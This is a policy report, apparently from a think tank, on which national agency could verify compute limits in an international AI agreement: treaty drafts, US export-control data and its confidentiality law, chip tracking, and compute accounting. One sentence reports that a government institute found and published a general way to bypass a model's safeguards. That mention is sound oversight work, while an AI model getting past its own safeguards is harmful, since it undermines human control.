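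Domestic regulators would do nearly all the work. They would license AI models trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run), the firms that train such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for every such chip it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers training frontier models. Of the plans discussed here, this one comes closest to describing a compute authority.

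A country would have to report to the international body on its laws and how well it enforced them. The body could optionally track who owned AI chips and where they were. It would not normally inspect the leading companies, because Trager and colleagues think that inspectors who looked closely enough to judge safety would probably learn technical secrets and spread them. The proposal's main protection against such leaks is to have each country inspect its own companies.

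This protection makes verification less credible, as Trager and colleagues' own report illustrates. Under their plan, a country without the staff to regulate AI could ask the international body to monitor its firms directly. To explain why outside monitoring is more credible, they quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency to a lift-inspection company and said that a sign saying "the owner of the house has inspected it" might not be as credible. The United States and China would be in the owner's position, since each would inspect its own companies. Certification would show that the regulator was competent in general, not that a particular data centre had obeyed the rules last month.

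The plan also excludes any AI that a state builds under its direct authority for its military or intelligence services, so rival governments would learn nothing from it about the projects that probably worry them most.

### The MIRI draft: foreign inspectors in the building

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, which it believes could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions of its Coalition Technical Body, which would function as an international AI agency.

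The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would first report it to the Technical Body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but the Technical Body could demand copies of the model during training and at the end. The national counterpart would therefore have to hand over or give access to the information that companies guard most closely.

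The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues give the speed of one H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. If chips run at half that speed, a reasonable guess for training, the limits are as follows.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
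| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s (the draft treaty's limit) | About 15 days | About 4 years |
| 1,000 H100s (roughly the data-centre limit in Trager and colleagues' plan) | About 6 hours | About 23 days |

A cluster just small enough to escape licensing under Trager and colleagues' plan could train a licensable model in about three weeks. The developer would still need a licence, but the data centre would not have to report the run. The draft treaty largely closes this gap by covering many more sites, probably including universities and small cloud companies. A domestic authority would have to find and register them all.

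Scher and colleagues expect "a combination of existing and new authorities" on the domestic side. They mention US export controls and nuclear inspections as precedents and want intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to help find chips. They do not treat a single specialist regulator as necessary.

Under one clause, the head of the Technical Body could change a training threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. BIS issued its final rules for nuclear inspections almost two years after Congress passed the law behind them, and going from draft to final rules alone took about three months. At that speed, the thirty days would run out before an emergency limit bound any American company. National law would have to let whichever agency served as the counterpart apply a new international limit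 at once, and Congress might be reluctant to allow that.

The three designs divide the work in different ways.

| Proposal | Who would hold the compute records | Who would inspect | What the country would owe the international body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield | Domestic regulators and auditors, plus a chip register shared among allies | Domestic regulators, with international inspectors later | Rules that meet common standards, remote monitoring and eventually access |
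| Trager and colleagues | Domestic regulators, with optional international tracking of chips | Domestic regulators, or the international body if a country asks | Evidence that its laws and enforcement meet the standard |
| Scher and colleagues | The Technical Body receives reports; domestic agencies help to locate chips | American and Chinese inspectors, with the Technical Body | Reports before large training runs, access to code and data, and copies of models |

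Two other plans from 2024 are similar. Gladstone AI, an American company, proposed a new domestic agency in its action plan. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, also favours regulating compute. According to the review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), it prefers a limit on training computation to one on model size because computation is easier to monitor. Agreement on this point is common, but it leaves open who should do the monitoring.

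### The case for a dedicated authority

There are three main arguments for a dedicated compute authority. One technical register could serve both domestic law and a treaty. Foreign inspectors would trust an agency more if its job was safety. And officials whose job is to deny chips to rival countries would not hold the records.

The claim about the register has the most support. A regulator that licensed data centres would need to know who owned the chips and which customers were training large models, and a treaty inspector would want many of the same facts. Belfield points out that the inspections he proposes for domestic safety rules could also detect smuggled chips. Companies would have to report only once, and daily domestic use would help expose mistakes in the register.

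A treaty might still need details that domestic law did not require, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Legislators could reduce this risk for AI by writing the domestic forms with a treaty in mind. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a global register that would track chips across borders. If other countries accepted the register, a national authority would mainly supply and correct its own country's entries.

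Any competent agency could keep a shared register. Belfield's register would start as a tool for keeping chips away from forbidden buyers, which is export-control work. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that one central AI regulator would probably work better than several, partly because legislators would struggle to write separate standards for each use of AI. That is a sensible point about medical or banking software, but it has little to do with who should count chips. Trager and colleagues don't pursue the question, and their plan assumes that countries with advanced AI have already started to regulate it.

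The claim about a safety mandate is weaker. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the international body would judge a country by its laws, its capacity to enforce them and perhaps its results. A country could therefore pass with an export-control agency that enforced the rules well, and having a safety regulator would not be enough if it enforced them badly. Scher and colleagues give the counterpart's purpose even less weight. They assume so little trust between the United States and China that each country sends its own inspectors.

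A safety mandate would probably help most among allies, who might let a regulator they respected do part of the checking, as the IAEA does with national authorities that keep good accounts. It could also help rivals settle small disputes. If 1,400 chips were missing and the regulator said they were out for repair, inspectors would still want to see the invoices, but they might be more willing to believe an agency with a history of fining data centres for poor record-keeping.

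All three main plans use export controls to make the agreement work, and none argues for separating compute records from those controls. Belfield's plan would allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that met the international agency's standards. Trager and colleagues would let countries make certification a condition of buying chips, and Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the treaty. An official who ran the compute register would therefore have to work closely with export officials, even if they had separate offices.

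There is still a good argument for separation, as Belfield's plan shows. He wants data-centre inspections to reveal smuggled chips. Suppose China declared the serial numbers of 50,000 chips, and 3,000 of them had reached China in breach of US export rules. American officials would want to trace and prosecute the sellers. Foreseeing this, China might refuse to declare any serial numbers, and inspectors would lose the best means of matching chips to shipping records.

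A new agency would not solve this problem by itself, because it could still pass the list to BIS. China would need a rule barring all American agencies from using treaty data to enforce export controls, and some way to detect violations. Such a rule could bind BIS too, but outsiders would find it more credible if the treaty staff worked elsewhere. That added credibility seems to be the strongest reason for a separate authority, though it depends more on the legal rule than on the agency's name.

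Existing AI safety institutes might also do part of the job. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving oversight to an international network of these institutes, with the authority to pause dangerous development. The institutes already have a safety mandate and some experience working together, and the British and American ones agreed to share information and exchange staff. But their expertise is in testing models. To determine how many chips a country has, they would need legal power over companies and a new staff of accountants and inspectors. A government that added these would in effect be building a compute authority inside its safety institute, which may be a good place for one.

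### The American debate over an AI regulator

In the summer of 2026, American politicians and companies were arguing about a different kind of regulator. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published later that month, companies would submit new models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

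Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing it.

Other proposals would give the government a larger role. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, lists two from senators. Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development until the country had a new cabinet agency for it, and John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release.

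On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took this as a warning about any federal regulator. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* that June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could dismiss the head of an AI agency, whatever Congress wrote about its independence. In the Treasury's version, even an industry-run body would report to an official whom the president could dismiss.

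If Gadinis is right about the law, the choice between BIS and a new commission matters less than it once did. Congress could still protect a compute authority from the companies it regulated by controlling who paid for it and who could work there, but could do much less to protect it from the president. Other governments would have to assume that a president who turned against an AI agreement could order the authority to stop cooperating, much as Iran's parliament passed a law restricting the country's nuclear authority.

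This is less damaging to a treaty than to domestic regulation. Gadinis wants a regulator that the public can trust to restrain companies even when the president does not want them restrained. An international inspectorate would check the American authority's figures anyway, so it mainly needs the authority to be competent and to have legal power over data centres. Independence from the White House would be welcome, but the IAEA routinely works with national authorities that are not independent of their governments.

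The American proposals also concern models more than chips. Hassabis's body would test a finished model and Thune's office could stop its release, and neither would need a list of the country's data centres. Congress could therefore create an AI regulator and still leave nobody able to complete a treaty declaration about compute. A requirement to register large data centres would be fairly simple to include in the same bill, but much harder to add later, once companies had adjusted to a regulator that did not require registration.

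### Could a private or voluntary body be the counterpart?

A private body could handle some of the four jobs of a national counterpart, most easily collecting records. An industry organisation could keep a chip register, and its staff might know data centres better than civil servants do. Private auditors could also count chips, as accountants check a company's inventory.

Giving such a body legal power is harder. Under Hassabis's plan, a company that refused to take part could eventually lose the right to release its models in the United States. That would be a serious penalty for a developer that sells to the public, but it would not affect a company that trained a model and used it only in-house, or a data-centre owner that had no models to release. For an agreement about compute, Congress would have to make membership a condition of running a large data centre.

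The government would still have to admit the inspectors, because an industry body cannot issue visas, get a warrant against a company that refuses entry, or decide that a room must stay closed for national security reasons. The industry body's engineers could prepare the site and join the host team, but a government official would have to lead the team.

An industry-funded body's answers to inspectors would raise doubts about its independence. If it reported that a member company's missing chips were all being repaired, for example, inspectors would know that the member helped to pay its staff. A Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other borrowers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones on its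 board, though critics still worry that the public governors' interests may shift. According to the same article, allied governments would probably hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. Rival governments would presumably be more reluctant.

Secrecy would create a problem that FINRA has never had. The tests Hassabis proposes could reveal, for instance, that a model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The government might classify that finding, and the private body would then need official permission to discuss it with anyone abroad. A list of chips would be less sensitive, so a private body that only kept the register might avoid much of this problem.

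Gadinis offers a more encouraging precedent from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it privately for years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it reformed. In 2001 the standards board separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members gave up their outside jobs. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. A private board could plausibly write rules for counting chips in the same way, for both American and foreign auditors to apply, but accounting standards have force because governments make companies follow them.

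Voluntary arrangements can work while everyone has a reason to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general method of bypassing its safeguards and published the result. This required OpenAI's agreement, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies still grant such access one release at a time. An inspector looking for a treaty breach would be asking for access when the company had most reason to refuse. A government could let a private body do the counting and paperwork, but a public agency would have to sign the declaration and be able to compel access.

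## Compute data at the US export-control agency: what it holds and may share

BIS is probably the US public agency with the most experience tracking AI chips. It decides which advanced chips may go abroad, and since November 2026 it has also regulated who may rent them there. It already hosts IAEA inspectors, so a government that needed a national counterpart quickly might well turn to it.

The best argument against using BIS data to verify a treaty is that BIS collects it to learn who has advanced chips and keep them away from China and some other countries. If a treaty opened BIS's files to Chinese inspectors, they would learn which suspicious shipments BIS had noticed and could work out which it had missed. They would also see which Malaysian or Singaporean companies had told BIS about their Chinese customers, and those companies would tell BIS as little as possible in future. BIS officials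 would therefore have good reason to hand over the minimum, even if the law allowed more. China would also expect BIS to use any Chinese declaration to hunt for smugglers.

This is a better argument than the complaint that BIS treats data as sensitive, since the NRC does too. It applies even if the law allows sharing, as long as officials do their main job well. But it assumes that BIS has the data inspectors would want and that another agency could share it more freely.

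### The reports BIS proposed in 2024

BIS has tried to collect compute data inside the United States too. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest AI models and computing clusters to the Department of Commerce, which assigned the task of collecting the reports to BIS. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

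Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS every quarter if it planned, in the next six months, to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. At the H100's usual training speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the cluster threshold comes to about 101,000 of these chips. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

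BIS would respond to each notification with questions about the company's training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The company would have 30 days to reply, 14 days to complete a partial reply, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The executive order also required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

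A treaty declaration could require much the same information. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover far smaller training runs, but it would also require reports before a run starts. The reasons given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also went beyond export control. BIS wanted to know whether the defence industry could rely on American models, and it described the reports as vital for making AI safe, reliable and resistant to cyberattack. Its legal power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence and has nothing to do with exports. BIS, an export-control agency, thus came close to running a domestic register of the largest AI clusters.

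The quarterly reports apparently never began. The proposal was still not final in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the law firm Jenner & Block refers to it as repealed in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The proposal's title appears in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but BIS does not seem to have issued a final version.

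Revoking the order ended the instruction to collect reports but left the underlying power in place, and a president can use it for as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. BIS presumably still has the answers to its January 2024 survey, but they are almost three years old and would be of little use to an inspector now.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

American rules have long stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for some time the companies appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. In May 2025 BIS also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports from the last days of the Biden administration. A year later nobody outside the trade could tell how many chips had gone to Chinese companies' units abroad. One industry source guessed hundreds of thousands, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt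 Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. BIS may not have known either, because exporters don't apply for a licence when a sale doesn't need one.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An interim final rule applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027.

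Under the central provision, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules. The basic step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP is twice the number of these steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

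2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay below the 12,000,000 limit and a 758th crosses it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
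| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to the computing power that the covered companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. A data centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is below the limit, while one with 800 that rents them all to a single Chinese company is above it. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two addresses.

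A Chinese company using 757 H100s at half their top speed could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Trager and colleagues would require a licence for a model trained with that much compute. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal, would take more than eight years. The company could also rent from several unconnected data centres, though training one large model that way would be hard.

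### What sellers must find out

An American server maker that wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan has to ask how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether anyone based in China or another covered country owns or controls any of those customers, even indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

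The questions also cover the customers' own clients. A Japanese customer that trains models for a Chinese company can bring the data centre within the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The seller must also warn the data centre that it will need BIS's permission if it later starts serving covered companies above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

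Much of this information will stay with the companies. BIS expects sellers to keep records of the checks and to be able to produce them, but it will see most of these records only if it investigates or someone applies for a licence. BIS therefore has no list of everyone renting American chips abroad that it could share with an inspector.

BIS will receive one regular stream of data. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. It exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller reports these sales to BIS each month. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) lists what the reports must contain: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.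 The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, about thirty days sooner than nuclear operators' governments must report a change in stock to the IAEA. They resemble the shipping half of a chip register, but they need not include serial numbers.

Licence applications contain more information. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the agency reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Since January 2026 it has considered them case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Applicants have to describe the physical security of the place where the chips will end up, according to Mayer Brown (2026), so BIS may hold descriptions of how Chinese data centres protect their buildings. Neither China nor an American company would want such descriptions of its own data centres in an international file.

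A court challenge could interrupt some of these reports. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clear authority over such rentals. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill of this kind, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS had the legal power to impose every part of the rule. This uncertainty is another reason to give an AI agreement its own reporting statute.

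### What BIS would not know about American data centres

The November rule does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, because they have not been exported. A company could install 100,000 chips in Texas without reporting them under the rule. According to the National Law Review's interpretation, the new limit would not apply even if the company rented those chips to a Chinese customer. The 2024 proposal has apparently been abandoned, so BIS has no regular reports on domestic clusters and probably knows less about 100,000 chips in Texas than about 1,000 in Malaysia.

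Even if BIS shared everything it gets under the November rule, foreign inspectors would not learn how many chips American data centres hold. For verification, this gap is a bigger problem than secrecy. BIS's export records would be more useful for inspections in other countries. If Brazil declared 20,000 chips, for example, inspectors could use BIS's monthly reports and licences to check whether American sellers had sent more.

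A country can close this kind of gap without creating a new agency. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). His ministry also runs Malaysia's export controls. Congress could have BIS collect similar disclosures, as Biden's executive order tried to do. A dedicated compute authority would need the same legislation, plus staff and a budget.

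### What the confidentiality laws forbid

Two confidentiality provisions matter most. Section 4820(h) of title 50 of the U.S. Code protects what BIS collects under the export-control statute, including licence applications, required reports and evidence from investigations. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act protects answers to surveys such as the January 2024 survey, and would have protected the quarterly reports.

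| | Section 4820(h) | Section 705(d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it forbids | Public disclosure | Publishing or disclosing the information |
| Who can release the information | The Secretary of Commerce | The president |
| What that person must decide | That release is in the national interest | That withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence |
| Criminal penalty in the provision | None | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
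| Disclosure to a foreign or international body | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The wording differs in a way that would matter to an international AI agency. Section 4820(h) requires BIS to keep the information from the public, and a confidential report to inspectors who have promised secrecy is arguably not public disclosure. The same subsection lets congressional committees see the information on request and directs enforcement agencies to exchange it, so Congress evidently did not intend to confine it to BIS.

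Congress also anticipated exchanges of information with other countries. The list of material protected from public disclosure includes information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", and the word "furnished" would make little sense if the government could never share such information. But this provision does not itself authorise BIS to send files abroad. A cautious government lawyer would first want a treaty, a statute or at least a decision by the Secretary.

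Section 705(d) is stricter, because giving a company's survey answers to a foreign inspector, even in confidence, would probably count as disclosing them. It covers information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential, and BIS said it would treat every answer under the 2024 proposal that way. Only the president could then release the answers, by finding that withholding them would harm national defence. A president who had just signed an AI agreement could plausibly make that finding, since the other side would stop reporting if the US did. But a later president could decide the opposite, so the finding is a poor basis for an annual declaration.

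Both provisions make secrecy the default and let political leaders make exceptions. Neither singles out foreigners, so neither supports the claim that the law forbids BIS to work with an international inspectorate. A compute statute could override the secrecy default, as the 1998 chemical weapons act did for companies' reports to the OPCW.

### Which reasons would follow the data

If Congress moved compute records to a new authority, some reasons for withholding them would move too.

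The statutory limits on sharing would depend on the law under which the compute authority collected the data. Section 4820(h) would not cover a register created by a different act. If the authority used the Defense Production Act for its surveys, section 705(d) would apply, because it restricts any agency that uses that power. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authorisation, so the authority's staff would need Congress's permission to share it, as BIS staff do.

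Intelligence would mostly stay at BIS. Its files on suspected smugglers may contain information from spies, informants or intercepted messages, which the government would refuse to show a rival whichever agency held it. A register of declared American data centres would contain little such information. The United States would face the same problem if it wanted to use intelligence to challenge another country's declaration, but the White House, rather than the keeper of the register, would decide how much to reveal.

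If another regulator held the data, the risk of an attack on data centres would remain and might grow. BIS doesn't have a full list of American sites, but a regulator that licensed data centres would have their addresses, power connections and perhaps guard routines, which would be far more useful to an attacker. It could keep the guard routines out of its international declarations, but not all of the addresses.

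A compute regulator would also hold company secrets, and it would hold more of them than BIS does if it knew more about data centres. A leak could harm customers just as much, and operators would demand the same protections from either agency.

The conflict with denying chips to rivals is different, because it comes from BIS's own work. An official at a compute authority could give inspectors a list of chips without damaging a colleague's case. Companies might also be more open with an agency that did not prosecute export offences. In its November rule, BIS announced that a 2023 rule had always covered exports to data centres whose main user was a Chinese company, and told companies that had broken it to report themselves. A data-centre operator that read this would think carefully before volunteering anything else to BIS.

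A new agency would only partly remove this conflict, because BIS does not set the policy alone. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The White House could order a compute authority to withhold a list of chips from China, just as it could order BIS to. If it wanted to share the list, it could overrule reluctant officials at BIS, but they would still prepare the files and might do so slowly. Congress could reduce that risk by creating a separate treaty office inside BIS, with its own staff and a ban on passing its data to export investigators.

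### American inspectors in Chinese factories

BIS has long sent its own officials to inspect buyers in China, in visits it calls end-use checks. Before it approves a sensitive export, it may send an official to confirm that the buyer exists and plausibly needs the goods. After delivery, an official may visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Since the US and Chinese governments reached an understanding in 2004, BIS has arranged its checks in China with the Ministry of Commerce. BIS tells the ministry which company it wants to visit and about which shipment, and Chinese officials go along.

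The Ministry of Commerce also licenses China's sensitive exports, including rare earths. The arrangement is therefore between the export-control agencies of two rivals, and one gives the other company names and transaction details so that inspectors can visit. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such agencies cannot handle inspections with a rival.

Visits under the arrangement were often late or did not take place. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which for many goods amounts to a ban. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks.

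China had a clear reason to cooperate because its companies wanted the goods, but that reason would be weaker for AI chips if China decided to do without American ones. Chinese officials also don't make similar visits to American companies, so nobody knows how BIS would respond if the Ministry of Commerce asked to count chips in the United States.

### What export-control agencies tell one another

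The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members include Russia but not China. When a member refuses to export one of the more sensitive civilian goods to a country outside the group, it is supposed to tell the others within 60 days. The notice lists the goods, the quantity, the intended buyer and the reason for refusing. Members treat the notices as confidential diplomatic messages.

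These notices contain buyers' names and governments' suspicions about them, which are among the most sensitive information in an export-control file. Yet the United States has for decades belonged to a group that exchanges such information and includes Russia. It also shares enforcement information with its closest allies, and in 2023 BIS formed a group for this purpose with its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

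Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another when they refuse an export license, so that a buyer turned down in one country cannot simply go to another. This exchange helps BIS with its main job, while an AI agreement might require it to share data that would make that job harder. Wassenaar members also do not inspect one another, and each decides how to apply the common rules. Western governments have presumably shared less with Russia, which is also a member, since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The group never adopted the main US limits on AI chips, so its members probably do not exchange notices about them.

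How much a government shares seems to depend on who receives the information and what the government gains. BIS shares the most with allies and somewhat less with a mixed group. It gives China only the information needed to arrange a visit that BIS wants. A compute authority would probably follow a similar order, since it would work for the same government.

### China's objection to chip tracking

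China also has concerns about compute data. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and which supporters wanted in order to catch smugglers. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would allow remote access or control. Two weeks later Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers they thought might be diverted to China.

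The dispute supports separating treaty data from export controls. A location check could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but American lawmakers had proposed it to enforce export bans, so China had good reason to treat it as a threat.

China might not have accepted the same feature from an American compute authority either. An American company would still have built it into the chip, and Chinese engineers would have had to take the company's word about what else the chip could do. China might be more willing to accept it if the tracking also covered chips in the United States, if the reports went to a body with Chinese staff, and if Chinese engineers could examine the hardware first. The first two conditions would have to be in the agreement itself, while the third depends on how much of its designs Nvidia would let foreigners see.

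## How inspections could limit what foreign inspectors learn

China has complained about tracking features, and BIS would probably be reluctant to open its files, because each government expects its rival to end up with the data. But inspectors often need only the answer to a question, such as whether a building contains more chips than its owner declared. Under managed access, a company can already screen off a secret machine while inspectors count the finished parts. Researchers hope to do something similar for AI with sensors, software and cryptography. If they succeed, it should matter less which agency deals with the inspectors, since that agency would have less to reveal.

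### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues describe verification using two roles from computer security. A "Prover" tries to show that it has kept the rules, and a "Verifier" checks whether it has. In an international agreement, the Prover could be a government and the Verifier a rival government or a third party. They interviewed 18 experts to test their findings, but RAND, an American research organisation, released the study as a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

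Their approach is compute accounting, in which the Verifier tries to establish that permitted work explains all the large-scale use of a country's AI chips. This is similar to the material accounting that tracks a country's uranium, but the unit is one hour on one chip instead of a kilogram.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator declares jobs that took 6.9 million, inspectors confirm them, and 300,000 hours remain unexplained. At half its top speed an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the unexplained time could hold roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That is too little for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the licensing threshold in Trager and colleagues' plan, but more than fifty times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. To rule out a run of 10^22 FLOP at this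 site, inspectors would have to explain all but about 5,600 of the 7.2 million hours. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours at other sites and in other months.

Under Baker and colleagues' framework, inspectors check that the declared jobs ran as described, that the rules allowed those jobs, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that the country declared every large data centre and every large scattered collection of chips. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these four checks, so making the other three stricter would add little.

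There are six largely independent ways, or layers, of making these checks. Three use hardware: security features inside the AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely mostly on people who know what happened: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. A complete layer could in principle cover all four checks, so using several would give inspectors a fallback if one failed. The layers also protect one another. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and in a workforce that size an order to tamper with a sensor might reach someone willing to report it. This protection would weaken if AI took over more of the engineering.

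The hardware layers deal with the most sensitive evidence, such as a model's weights and code. Inspectors could check whether a declared job produced the declared model by repeating randomly chosen segments of the training and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a "trusted cluster", where the inspecting side supplies and runs the machines while the host controls what leaves the building. The host might release only a pass or fail result. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together, designed so that neither can read what the other puts in.

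A "fail" result with no details protects the host's secrets, but the host can't tell what it needs to explain. The job might have broken the rules, or a technician might have loaded the wrong file. Harack and colleagues point out that negotiators would have to decide whether people should step in when an automatic test gives an unclear result. Those people would learn more than the test revealed, so the agreement would also have to specify what they could see and report.

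### Checking a register without reading all of it

A chip register is much simpler than a training run, and arms-control researchers have worked out a way to check such a list. Their method uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe.

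*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a version designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of talks. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. With a commitment, it could fix the whole list on the first day and reveal the sites one at a time as the talks advanced. A list of data-centre addresses carries a similar risk.

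To use the method, a national counterpart could, for example, register 1,000 racks of AI chips and write an entry for each, with the rack's position, its owner, and the type and serial numbers of its chips. It would add a long random number to every entry so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing.

The counterpart then puts each entry through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, such as one of 256 bits. Changing one digit of the entry produces a completely different code, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The counterpart joins the 1,000 codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one code remains, which takes ten rounds. That last code is the commitment, which the counterpart gives to the inspectors.

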